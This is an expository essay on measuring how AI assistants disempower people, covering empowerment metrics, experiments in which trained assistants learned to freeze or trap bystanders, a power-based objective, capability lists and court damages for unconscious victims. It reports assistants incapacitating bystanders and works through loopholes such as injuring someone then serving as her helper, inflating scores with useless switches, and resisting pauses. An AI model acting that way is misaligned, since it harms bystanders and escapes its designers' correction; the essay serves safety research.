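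The frozen woman gets the lowest possible score, whereas a measure based on complaints would record no loss. Salge and colleagues even treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

The last row shows the difference between two versions of the measure. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses the version in the right-hand column and calls it effective empowerment. This version is easier to estimate because a program can sample what people actually do, but not what they might do under a better plan. Yang and colleagues also use it.

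### Helping someone without knowing the goal

Researchers first used empowerment to motivate a robot or simulated animal that had no task, and later tried to use it on people's behalf. In 2017, for example, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Asimov's three laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) lists this and the other attempts.

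In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method and tested it with real users, who had to land a simulated spacecraft. They also ran a grid test in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and the assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. With four blocks around a person in the centre, an assistant that guessed the goal from two candidates always succeeded if one of them was the true goal. If neither was, it succeeded 55% of the time. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it and gave the assistant no further clues. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the guessing assistant had the true goal among its candidates.

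*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extends the approach to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It also proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward, assuming her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the objective to language-model assistants.

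All this work on assistance considers one person and one helper. Salge and colleagues had already noted that when several agents share a space, one can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing another's.

### A loss relative to another assistant

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same environment, with the same user and the same bystander:

disempowerment = bystander's total empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's total empowerment with the trained assistant

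The total adds up the bystander's empowerment at every step of an episode, with later steps discounted. A positive result means that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander compared with the reference assistant, which might choose its moves at random.

Because the comparison covers whole episodes, it avoids the flaw that gave permanent sedation a small penalty in the ten-day example. An assistant that permanently froze the bystander on the first step would add to the loss at every later step. Within an episode, though, gains can cancel losses because the gains are not cut off at zero.

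The measure also detects some losses that reachability misses. Yang and colleagues point out that a state may remain accessible only because somebody else makes it happen. If the delivery robot locked the woman in her flat, kept the key and took her out each day at a time it chose, she would still reach the street, but her actions would not affect when.

Their theorem concerns actions that help the user and hurt the bystander, relative to the reference assistant. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does. If the bystander loses more from the extra actions than it gains elsewhere, the trained assistant disempowers it. For example, if the bystander loses half a bit from each of four extra actions, it loses 2 bits in total. If it gains at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, it ends up at least half a bit worse off. The theorem does little more than add up gains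 and losses, and it leaves open when an assistant will learn to prefer such actions. One structural case that Yang and colleagues identify is a bottleneck that the assistant controls.

### Boxes, hallways and the freeze

The test worlds, called Disempower-Grid, contain walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two simulated people earn 1 point whenever they reach their goal squares, and in most versions a new goal then appears elsewhere. They follow fixed policies, so they do not learn to work around the assistant. Their rewards are independent, so neither gains directly from the other's failure.

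The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used hand-drawn layouts and four kinds of assistant. One moved around the grid and could push or pull boxes next to it. In the main example, it pushed a box to free the user, which blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. A weaker assistant that could push but not pull helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much. A third had no body and could move any box on the grid.

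The fourth assistant, which Yang and colleagues trained only to raise the user's empowerment, could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, while the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

In an invented example, a user and a bystander stand at opposite ends of a passage with room for one. At each step, each of them either waits or tries to enter, with equal probability, and if both try, neither gets in. The user's attempts succeed half the time, so the user's choice carries 0.31 bits of information about where the user will be. If the assistant freezes the bystander outside the passage, the user's attempts always succeed and the user's choice carries 1 bit. The same measure for the bystander drops from 0.31 bits to zero. The assistant can have a reason to freeze the bystander even if no one rewarded it for hurting them,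 because a moving bystander makes the results of the user's actions less predictable.

The freezing in these tests is therefore a by-product of helping someone else. The results show that an assistant can learn through ordinary training to incapacitate someone when that move is available and useful. They don't show an AI gaming a harm penalty, because Disempower-Grid doesn't contain one.

### How often it happens

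Hand-drawn layouts can't show how common the effect is, so for the revised paper Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid. They trained assistants at four levels of ability and compared two objectives. The first was to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal. The second, which they call goal inference, rewards the assistant for making the user likely to reach their goal. Despite the name, the assistant doesn't have to infer the goal, because the program gives it that information.

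The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the condition. Both extremes occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96% under goal inference and 27% under empowerment maximisation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a range of 27% to 56% for empowerment maximisation overall, so the assistant that could freeze the bystander had the lowest rate of any with this objective.

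Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment depends on the assistant's policy as well as on the layout. They suggest that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help the user with less unintended harm to others. The gap may come from what each objective rewards. An assistant that knows the user's destination benefits from anything that speeds up that trip, including holding the bystander still whenever the two might cross paths, but gains nothing from free space elsewhere. An assistant that maximises empowerment has to clear space around the user, which the bystander can also use. The rates alone can't confirm this explanation, because they are based on counts of layouts and don't separate losses caused by freezing from those caused by boxes.

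The choice of reference could also have lowered the rates for the assistant that can freeze. The reference assistant picks moves at random, so it will sometimes freeze the bystander too. If freezing were one of 20 possible moves and lasted three steps, a random assistant would keep the bystander frozen about 14% of the time. A trained assistant that froze the bystander equally often, but on purpose and at the moments most useful to the user, might show no loss against that reference. This can't explain the gap between the two objectives, because both are measured against the same reference, but it could help explain why the rate for empowerment maximisation is lower with the freeze than without it. Using a reference assistant that does nothing would remove the problem.

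The rates also don't predict what would happen in an ordinary building. The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot with few exits and puts boxes around that spot. It keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest route and discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach its goal. The user therefore needs help from the start, while the bystander mostly needs the assistant not to interfere.

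### Left in the corner

In another example, the assistant leaves the bystander trapped behind boxes in a corner. No matter who put the boxes there, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment has no reason to use a move to let the bystander out. In the hallway example, too, the assistant could have pulled the box back once the user was free, but it never did.

Whether an omission counts as a loss depends on the reference assistant. Suppose boxes trap the bystander from the start of a 50-step episode, and a random assistant would happen to free it halfway through by shifting one of them. If the actual assistant ignores the bystander, the bystander loses 25 steps of influence relative to the random reference, but none relative to an assistant that does nothing. Replacing the random reference with an inactive one would therefore remove the problem of accidental freezing, but the measure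 would no longer count a failure to rescue.

The inactive reference is probably the better choice for a harm penalty, because the help a random assistant gives by accident is a strange standard for what a bystander is owed. If the assistant put the box in place, the loss still counts under the inactive reference for as long as the box stays there, which gives an assistant with a penalty a reason to go back and move it.

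### Adding the bystander to the objective

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 variations of one layout, made by moving the goals and a key that an agent must pick up first. The assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box.

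In those 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and had no significant effect in the rest. (An appendix to the first version gives slightly different counts, with a rise in 51 layouts and none in 55.) Where it rose, the bystander's empowerment ended up only about 2% above its level with a random assistant. The bystander also earned more reward than under the user-only objective, but the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues question whether this still counts as effective assistance to the user, but add that accepting the user's loss may fit better with society's wider values.

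The assistant in this test could push and pull boxes but could not freeze anyone, so the result does not show whether the remedy would prevent incapacitation. The remedy would fail in the narrow passage example. Before the freeze, the user and the bystander have 0.31 bits each, or 0.62 in total. Afterwards, the user has 1 bit and the bystander has none, so freezing the bystander raises the total and scores higher on the joint objective.

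A harm penalty on the bystander's loss would do better here if its weight β were high enough. The user gains 0.69 bits from the freeze and the bystander loses 0.31, so the penalty prevents it when β is above about 2.2. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the joint objective would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them can take. The assistant would need the same knowledge to apply a penalty on lost empowerment.

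### Habits, switches and zero

Effective empowerment would work only partly as a basis for such a penalty, because it depends on how a person behaves as well as on what she can do. If the delivery robot persuades the woman to stay in with her book every afternoon, her effective empowerment falls to zero even though the door is open. The measure therefore detects persuasion, which a count of lost options missed, but it would fall just as far if she had settled into a routine on her own. Comparing it with a reference corrects for this only if the designer can predict which habits she would have formed without the robot.

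The penalty also fails to protect people with settled habits. A woman who takes a walk every afternoon has an effective empowerment of zero, because nothing about her choice is uncertain. If the robot blocks her door, she stays in every afternoon and her effective empowerment is still zero, so the penalty would not count the loss of her walk. A robot that made her indecisive could even raise her effective empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in general, someone who pursues a known goal by a fixed plan generates none of the information that effective empowerment measures.

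The figures in Disempower-Grid largely avoid this problem because the program doesn't follow the formal definition. It tries each possible first move for the bystander, has everyone move at random after that, and records where the bystander ends up. The bystander's habits therefore don't directly affect the figures. Under the formal definition, the simulated bystander would often have had little influence to lose, because it follows planned routes to its goals.

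But the simulated futures also replace the trained assistant with a random one. If an assistant stood ready to block whichever exit the bystander chose, the bystander would have no influence over whether it got out, yet its estimated empowerment would stay high until the assistant moved a box.

Using the highest possible empowerment instead would remove the dependence on habits, but it would still value every kind of influence equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who compare empowerment with a measure of power based on attainable goals, give an example with four goals, seven switches and three steps. The person's empowerment is 9 bits when a robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip the switches, and 3.7 bits when the switches don't work but she can reach any goal. An AI with a penalty on lost empowerment could therefore confine someone and offset the lost empowerment by giving her switches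 that do nothing she cares about.

The measure also can't fall below zero. In the one-step table, the woman boxed into a corner and the woman frozen on the open floor both score zero, so once an AI has boxed someone in, freezing her as well adds nothing to the penalty. The same is true of the woman at the door. When she can either walk or read her book, her highest possible empowerment is 1 bit. Blocking the door leaves her only the book, and with one option her empowerment is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. Sedating her also leaves her at zero, although she can no longer read.

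## An AI objective built on what people are able to attain

Empowerment gives a useless switch the same value as an open front door. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham instead measure people's ability to attain goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the fullest account. It revises an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). Both versions draw on the capability approach in economics and philosophy, which judges how people fare by what they are really able to do and be.

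The proposed AI has one objective, to raise human power over the long term, and no separate task such as stacking crates. A designer could also turn this measure of human power into a capability-based penalty, which lowers an AI's score for reducing what people are able to attain.

### One person's power

A goal, in this framework, is a set of states of the world in which a person would have what she wanted. For each goal she might conceivably have, the AI estimates how well she would do if she pursued it:

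C = 1 if the goal is already met, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C at the next step

C is zero if the world reaches a final state without meeting the goal. As in the future-tasks method, γ is a discount factor, so a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps is worth γ³. The estimate takes account of how she would behave if she had that goal, and of how the AI and everyone else would behave. Her individual power, in bits, combines the results for all her possible goals:

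I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … )

A person who can choose with certainty among *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable control counts for more. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin decides between a different pair of outcomes, she can attain any of four goals, but only half the time. With ζ at 2, each goal contributes (½)² = ¼, and her power is log₂ (4 × ¼), or zero.

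Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. All goals must count equally, whatever they are about. Adding a goal that the person cannot reach must leave her power unchanged. Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase her power, which forces ζ to be greater than 1. If her life divides into two parts that don't affect each other, her total power must be the sum of her power in each, which leads to the logarithm. The axioms leave some choices open, so Heitzig and Potham take the simplest form of C that fits and suggest 2 as a natural value for ζ.

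They also require every state of the world to meet at least one possible goal. Besides walking and reading, the list of possible goals for the woman at the door must therefore include a goal that is met when she lies in bed and does nothing. The table applies the formula to a single afternoon, ignoring the discount.

| What the robot does | Goals she could attain | Her power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
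| Nothing | Walk, read, lie in bed | 1.58 |
| Persuades her that walks are worth little | Walk, read, lie in bed | 1.58 |
| Blocks the door | Read, lie in bed | 1 |
| Blocks the door and persuades her | Read, lie in bed | 1 |
| Blocks the door and sedates her | Lie in bed | 0 |

A penalty on the drop in her power would be 0.58 if the robot blocked the door and 1.58 if it also sedated her, which is the order a designer would want. In the previous section, empowerment was zero in both cases only because the example left out the option of doing nothing. With that option included, empowerment would fall in the same two steps.

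### Everyone's power

The next formula combines the power of all the people counted:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … )

The sum inside the brackets measures disempowerment. When ξ is 1, a person with no bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with one bit adds ½, and a person with ten bits adds about a thousandth. P rises as the sum falls.

Several axioms lead to this form. P must not depend on who holds which amount of power. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. For two equally powerful people, there must be some loss to one that no gain to the other can make up for. And adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, which Heitzig and Potham call "disempowerment focus".

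The following case is worked out from the formula and is not in either paper. Two people have 1 bit each, and ξ is 1.

| What happens | Tally | P |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep 1 bit | ½ + ½ = 1 | 0 |
| The AI incapacitates one of them | 1 + ½ = 1.5 | −0.585 |
| It also gives the other vast power | just over 1 | just under 0 |
| It drops one from the set of people counted | ½ | 1 |

Incapacitating one person lowers the score, and nothing the AI does for the other person can fully make up for it. Removing a person, however, raises the score by one bit, because someone who has been removed adds nothing to the sum, just like someone with unlimited power. Similarly, adding a third person with 1 bit would lower P from 0 to −0.585, even if she was glad to have joined.

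Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed set of people, and they don't propose dropping anyone from it. As with the harm penalty, fixing the set in advance removes the bonus for killing someone. A dead woman would still be counted, and her power could be about zero, like that of a permanently sedated woman. Heitzig and Potham expect problems in very large settings with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human.

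The third row of the table is an instance of a corollary. If *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to *k* people who start with 1 bit of choice each can make up for reducing another person from 1 bit to zero. With ξ at 1, the corollary covers gains to only one other person. If three people start with 1 bit each, the tally starts at 1.5. If the AI then incapacitates one of them and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the tally falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, and P goes up. To rule out such a trade against the gains of a thousand people, the designer would have to set ξ at about 10.

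People with many options get less protection. In the earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that with ξ at 1, an AI can make up for taking one option from a person who has many by giving two to someone who has just as many. If the recipient has twice as many, the AI would need to give five. Under a harm penalty that counts gains as zero, neither gain would offset the loss.

### Time and risk

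The last formula looks ahead over every future step *u*:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γᵣᵘ × 2^(−ηP at step *u*))^ρ

Here γᵣ discounts the future, η sets how strongly the AI prefers P to stay even over time, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids risk. With η at 1 and no discounting, two days with P at 1 give a sum of ½ + ½ = 1. One day at 0 followed by one at 2 gives 1 + ¼ = 1.25, which is worse, even though the average P is the same. The AI then chooses among its actions at random, giving higher probability to those that lead to a higher L. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximisation because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it could do great damage to those aspects.

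Because the sum runs over the whole future, permanent sedation no longer counts as a single bad day. If each of the robot's ten days is a separate step, the woman is the only person, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1, then a free day adds ⅓ to the sum, a day behind a blocked door adds ½ and a sedated day adds 1. Ten days of blocking therefore add 5, while sedating her from the first day adds 10. The score also doesn't subtract a baseline, so the robot has none to reset.

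But under this formula, the removal problem also applies to time steps. Every step adds something to the sum, so a future with fewer steps gets a better score. If P is zero every day, ten days give an L of −3.3 and one day gives 0. An AI could therefore gain by bringing about a final state early, much as the acting agent in Craft World gained by moving another agent to a state with no further penalties. This too is a derivation from the equations. The designer can remove this incentive by making the time steps continue after any disaster, as Heitzig and Potham do in one of their examples, where the state in which someone has destroyed the robot repeats for ever.

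They also describe how an AI with a different job could use the measure as a limit. An action would be permissible only if expected long-term power stayed at least as high as if today's aggregate power lasted forever. A robot could then stack crates within that limit. Permanent sedation would usually fail the test when the robot first considered it, since the lost power lies in the future. Like the resetting baseline, though, the limit is always set from the current state of the world, so once somebody has sedated the woman, it gives the robot no reason to wake her. And because the test applies to aggregate power, gains to other people can still offset some losses to her.

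### Goals met by luck or by other people

A sedated person's power can be above zero, depending on how the designer defines the possible goals. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham recommend goals that don't overlap, so that every course of events meets exactly one of them. If the sedated person has no influence, her chances of attaining the goals add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1 and her power is at most zero. It is zero if her fate is fixed and −log₂ *k* if chance picks one of *k* equally likely fates.

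The 2026 version requires only that every state meet at least one goal, so goals can now overlap, and the world can meet one goal after another. Suppose the designer records the goal of a walk as "being outdoors", and a carer wheels the sleeping woman into the garden every afternoon. She attains two of her three possible goals, lying in bed and being outdoors, so she has 1 bit, as much as she had when she was awake behind the crates.

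Heitzig and Potham offer a variant in which every possible state of the world is a goal, so nobody has to list the goals. The effect is larger in this variant. If the world runs through eleven different states in a fixed order, and γ is 0.99, a person who sleeps through all of them scores 3.3 bits. Someone who could choose between two new states at each of the ten steps would score 10.7. Sedation still lowers a person's score a great deal, but the sleeper's score depends on how eventful and predictable her surroundings are.

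A measure of what people can attain should not exclude all help from others. A woman who can't walk, but whose assistant takes her wherever she asks, is able to go to the park. She differs from a sedated woman because somebody responds to her wishes. She can't be both in bed and in the garden at noon, so she can be sure of attaining whichever she chooses only if what happens depends on what she wants. Using goals that exclude one another, as the 2025 version does, therefore distinguishes an assisted person from a sedated one.

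They don't deal with a robot that makes itself the assistant, because the AI's own behaviour is part of the estimate of C. If the robot broke the woman's legs and then carried her anywhere she asked, promptly and without fail, her power would stay at 1.58 bits and a penalty on lost power would be zero. Heitzig and Potham are aware that their objective can make people dependent on the AI, and they suggest making the AI assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working or turn into an agent that tries to reduce human power. The injury would then be penalised, but only modestly. If the woman could walk on her own but now needs a robot that has a 10% chance of failing that afternoon, C for the walk falls from 1 to 0.9 and her power from 1.58 to 1.49 bits.

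### Why changing her wants brings no gain

The AI doesn't know or try to learn which goals people have. Heitzig and Potham argue that human goals change and that behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably. They therefore count every possible goal, so an AI gains nothing by leading people to want less. Once the robot has blocked the door, the woman's power is 1 bit, whether she still wants her walk or has forgotten it. When the penalty depended on her frustration, or on values the system kept inferring from her behaviour, the robot could reduce it by changing what she wanted.

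For the same reason, this measure, like the count of lost options, misses persuasion that leaves the door open, as the second row of the table of her afternoon shows. An AI would lose nothing by this measure if it persuaded everybody in a city to stay at home but left every door open.

Deception can lower C when it makes her fail at something she might want. If the robot falsely tells her that the front door is locked, she would not try it even if she strongly wanted to walk, so C falls. The measure therefore treats lying about her options differently from trying to change what she wants, even if she spends the afternoon in her armchair either way.

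Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between their approach and an assistant that learns what people want. The AI would start out ignorant of people's goals, update its beliefs as it watched them, and weight each possible goal by its current probability. This would make it more helpful, but it could again reduce the measured loss by changing what people want. If the walk and the book are the only possible goals and start with equal weights, blocking the door lowers the woman's weighted power from 0 to log₂ 0.5, a loss of 1 bit. If the robot first persuades her to prefer the book, and the weight on walking falls to 0.1, the same block lowers her weighted power by only 0.15 bits. A designer who wanted to weight the goals could avoid this by fixing the weights before the AI acted.

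### The model of human behaviour

C depends on what a person would do to pursue a goal, so the AI needs a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make mistakes. In one of their models, the probability of picking the right action is e^b / (e^b + *k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options and *b* measures how clearly the person thinks. When ζ is 2, this gives the following figures for a person whose options each lead to a different goal.

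| Number of options | Power when thinking clearly (*b* = 3) | Power when drowsy (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | −0.89 |

The bottom row shows a loss that counting options would miss. A mild sedative leaves all ten options open but still lowers the person's score by more than 3 bits, because she can no longer make good use of them. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI with such a model has a reason to prefer states in which people think clearly.

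The right-hand column shows that once the person is drowsy, an AI can raise her measured power by taking away eight of her ten options. Heitzig and Potham prove that measured power is highest when a person has about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is roughly 19 for the clear-headed person and 2 for the drowsy one. They present this as considerate, and it can be, since their AI would not overwhelm people with choice as one that maximised empowerment would. But the number depends entirely on the AI's estimate of *b*, so an AI that underestimated people would have a reason to restrict them for their own good.

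Mistakes in the model can also hide an injury. Suppose the model of a woman's behaviour depends on where she is but not on whether she is awake. If she is sedated, the model still predicts that she would get up and take a walk if she wanted one, so C stays at 1. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, especially of human behaviour, so that the AI attributes power to people who have none. They call for independent teams to attack the whole approach and look for failures of this kind.

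Heitzig and Potham also warn that the AI might spread false beliefs about how other people will behave. In some situations everyone does better if everyone expects cooperation, even though the expectation is false, so spreading that belief would help people attain their goals. As a remedy, they suggest subtracting a term for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI's own model predicts. They also expect the AI to protect itself from destruction, and sometimes even from being paused, when people rely on its help.

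The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves tests to a companion paper. The earlier paper includes a small experiment in which a robot shares a grid with one simulated person, who is stuck behind a locked door. In each of five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment had no bystander, and the robot had no way to incapacitate anyone and no task that competed with helping. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether the measure would have stopped Yang and colleagues' assistants from freezing people.

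### A list of essential capabilities

Useless switches can inflate this measure too, because every goal counts equally. Suppose every state of the world is a possible goal, and the robot blocks the woman's door but hands her a panel with three switches that do nothing. She can now read or lie in bed with the switches in any of eight positions. That makes sixteen goals, or 4 bits, compared with 1.58 bits before the robot arrived. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a set of goals can distort the measure if some goals come in many more variations than others. Treating every state as a goal means the designer doesn't have to choose a set, but it also means that each switch position adds to the count.

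One alternative is to state which abilities matter. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) does this with a formal model of when an AI may affect someone. A person turns her resources into things she can do and be, which the capability approach calls functionings. What she can achieve depends on her own characteristics, such as strong legs or the ability to read, and on the society around her. The model applies two tests to the options she has left after the AI acts.

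The first test uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment. Each has a minimum level. If the person had a way of living that met all ten minimums before the AI acted, the AI must leave her at least one. The second test uses the person's own considered values. For each of the best lives open to her before, she must still have an option that is at least as good in every respect she cares about.

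Permanently sedating the woman fails both tests, as does locking her up alone. Blocking her door for an afternoon passes the first test but fails the second if her walk is part of what she regards as a good life and nothing else can replace it. The panel of switches doesn't change these results, because more of one ability can't make up for falling below the minimum in another. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) takes a similar position. On its interpretation of Nussbaum, people can add to the list but cannot remove a central capability without violating human dignity, and an increase in capabilities doesn't always make a life go better.

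Both tests give only a yes or no, not the size of a loss, so a robot could not weigh them against its reward for stacking crates. They would serve as limits rather than as a penalty. London and Heidari add that once a person has fallen below the minimum, an AI must at least not further reduce her access to the basic capabilities. Under that rule, a robot that had locked the woman up could not also sedate her on the grounds that she had nothing left to lose.

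The first test has a gap, however, if a program applies it literally. London and Heidari let the minimum levels depend on a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach levels that others can. An AI that injures a person severely enough could change her characteristics so that a lower minimum applies to her, and she might then pass the test. Using the minimum that applied to her before the AI acted would close the gap. London and Heidari intended the model to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary. They did not intend it for automatic use, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties.

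Heitzig and Potham object that such a list is hard to compile, and that an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. A program can count reachable states more easily than it can tell whether a person has enough affiliation or practical reason. The objection is fair, but choosing the possible goals involves some of the same judgements, as the switches show.

London and Heidari also leave open who must be counted and how to rank the interests of different people. They restrict the model to adults who are competent to make their own decisions, and treat each person's values as fixed. Blocking the woman's door therefore fails the second test even after the robot has talked her out of walking, because the test still uses her earlier values. Persuading her but leaving the door open usually passes both tests, because she keeps all her options, though London and Heidari count it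 as a wrong if the robot deceived her about those options. Another exception would be persuasion that damaged her practical reason, her ability to form and revise a plan for her own life, which is on Nussbaum's list.

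## Court damages for a person left unconscious

A permanently sedated woman has lost almost everything she could do, but she feels nothing about it. Courts have had to set damages for this kind of loss when a road accident or medical mistake left someone permanently unconscious. In September 1996, a motorcycle in Singapore knocked down Teng Eng, who was 67, and the brain injury left her in a persistent vegetative state. A court official assessed one part of her damages, for loss of amenities, at $80,000. A High Court judge cut it to $21,000 because she could not know what she had lost. In *Tan Kok Lam (next friend to Teng Eng) v Hong Choon Peng* (2001), Singapore's Court of Appeal restored the $80,000. The two courts agreed about her condition but disagreed about whether the size of the award should depend on her awareness of the loss.

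### Pain that needs awareness, and loss that does not

An injured person can claim for financial losses, such as lost earnings and the cost of care, and for losses that have no market price. English law, which Singapore followed on this point, divides the unpriced losses into two "heads". Pain and suffering covers what the victim feels, including anguish about the injury. Loss of amenity is the loss of the ability to enjoy life and do things. Courts usually award one sum for both, but they have to separate them when the claimant is unconscious, because she feels no pain and any award for unpriced losses must rest on loss of amenity alone.

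The first leading English case was *Wise v Kaye*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 1961. A road accident had left Veronica Wise, aged 20, unconscious, and after three and a half years in hospital she had no prospect of recovery. The trial judge awarded £15,000 in general damages, with nothing for pain, and the Court of Appeal upheld the sum by two to one. Lord Justice Upjohn reasoned that she had suffered the damage whether she knew of it or not, and that her ignorance mattered only for kinds of loss that require awareness, such as pain. Lord Justice Diplock dissented because he thought damages should depend on how much happiness she had lost, and being unconscious had spared her sorrow as well as depriving her of joy.

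In *West (H.) & Son Ltd v Shephard* (1963), the House of Lords considered damages for a 41-year-old mother of three who could no longer speak or leave her bed after a car accident, but who recognised relatives and showed which foods she liked. The trial judge awarded £17,500, more than Wise had received, because he thought she must have some knowledge of her condition. Three of the five law lords upheld the award. Lord Morris accepted that an unconscious person does not suffer losses that exist only when felt, but held that unconsciousness does not undo the loss of life's ordinary experiences.

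Lord Reid, dissenting, doubted that people with serious injuries mind the physical damage as much as the daily frustrations it causes. He argued that someone who feels none of those frustrations should get less compensation, but still some. Lord Devlin would have measured the loss mainly by the victim's sense of it. He suspected that his colleagues wanted wrongdoers to pay according to the gravity of the injury.

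The £2,500 difference between the two awards fits the dissents better than the majority's reasoning. Lord Reid recorded that neither woman received anything for pain and suffering, so the extra money for knowing about the injury was part of an award that was not supposed to depend on what the injured person felt.

The House of Lords kept the existing approach in *Lim Poh Choo* (decided in 1979, reported in 1980). A 36-year-old psychiatric registrar had suffered brain damage when she went into hospital for a minor operation, and was left only intermittently and barely sentient. The trial judge awarded her £20,000 for pain, suffering and loss of amenities. In 1978, a royal commission on injury compensation, the Pearson Commission, had recommended that permanently unconscious people receive no damages for non-financial loss. Lord Scarman upheld the award and left any such reform to Parliament.

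Parliament did not change this rule when it amended other parts of the law of damages in 1982, and the rule is still English law. The Law Commission's *Damages for Personal Injury* (1995) describes it as an entitlement to a substantial award, whether or not the money can comfort the claimant, but it lists the claimant's level of insight into the injury among the factors that affect the amount. In *Heil v Rankin* (2000), the Court of Appeal raised awards for serious injuries by up to a third without changing the principle.

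### Courts that wanted awareness

Australia's High Court disagreed in *Skelton v Collins* (1966). A traffic accident had left the 17-year-old claimant permanently unconscious, and doctors expected him to die within six months of the trial. By four to one, the judges held that he should receive only a moderate sum for the loss of amenities. *Damages for Personal Injuries in the Case of a Plaintiff Fully Aware*, a note in the *Sydney Law Review*, explains that they divided these damages into one part for what the victim has lost and another for how far he is aware of it, and that the claimant could claim only the first part.

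Justice Kitto's reasoning is closer to a harm penalty than the result suggests. He thought the value of the deprivation should decide the sum, and asked what the young man's experiences would have added up to if the accident hadn't cut them off. This question compares the outcome with a baseline, and for a healthy 17-year-old the answer could be very large. Kitto reached a small figure for two reasons. He offset the lost happiness by the unhappiness the young man would escape, and he followed an earlier House of Lords ruling that courts should put only a modest price on a lost life. A designer could ask the same question and still arrive at a heavy penalty.

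Justice Menzies, who dissented, thought the fundamental loss was the capacity to live one's life, including the capacity to suffer and endure. Using illustrative figures, he found it odd that a disabled man who is conscious and free of pain might receive £15,000, while a man with the same injuries who is also permanently unconscious might receive £5,000.

New York's highest court went further in *McDougald v. Garber* (1989). Emma McDougald, aged 31, was deprived of oxygen during a Caesarean section and fell into a permanent coma. A jury awarded her $1 million for conscious pain and suffering and $3.5 million for the loss of life's pleasures and pursuits, and the trial judge reduced the two awards to a single sum of $2 million. Chief Judge Wachtler, writing for the majority, held that a victim must have some awareness to recover anything for loss of enjoyment. The court ordered a new trial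 on this part of her damages because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury to assess lost enjoyment separately from pain and suffering, and without regard to her awareness. Judge Titone dissented, arguing that loss of enjoyment is an objective loss, separate from conscious suffering.

The majority required only "some level" of awareness and declined to grade it. That rule is practical for a jury, but a harm penalty that used it could count all of a woman's lost enjoyment while she was barely aware, then none of it once she was sedated slightly more, so the AI would gain most from that last small dose.

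An awareness test also depends on something outsiders can't observe directly. The Dutch lawyer Carel Stolker (1990), in *The Unconscious Plaintiff*, points out that nobody can be certain whether a patient is unconscious or merely unable to respond. An AI that paralysed a person but left her awake could therefore appear to have spared her all suffering. Lord Pearce, one of the majority in *West*, worried about the opposite error, that plaintiffs could win large awards by looking unhappy.

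### Cheaper to kill than to maim

People have long complained that the law makes it cheaper to kill someone than to injure them badly. *Benham v Gambling*, the 1941 ruling that Kitto relied on, concerned a child of two and a half who never woke after an accident and died the same day. The House of Lords set the damages for his lost life at £200. In *Andrews v Freeborough*, which followed a 1962 accident, the trial judge awarded £2,000 for a girl's injuries and loss of amenities before she died, four times the £500 awarded for her lost expectation of life.

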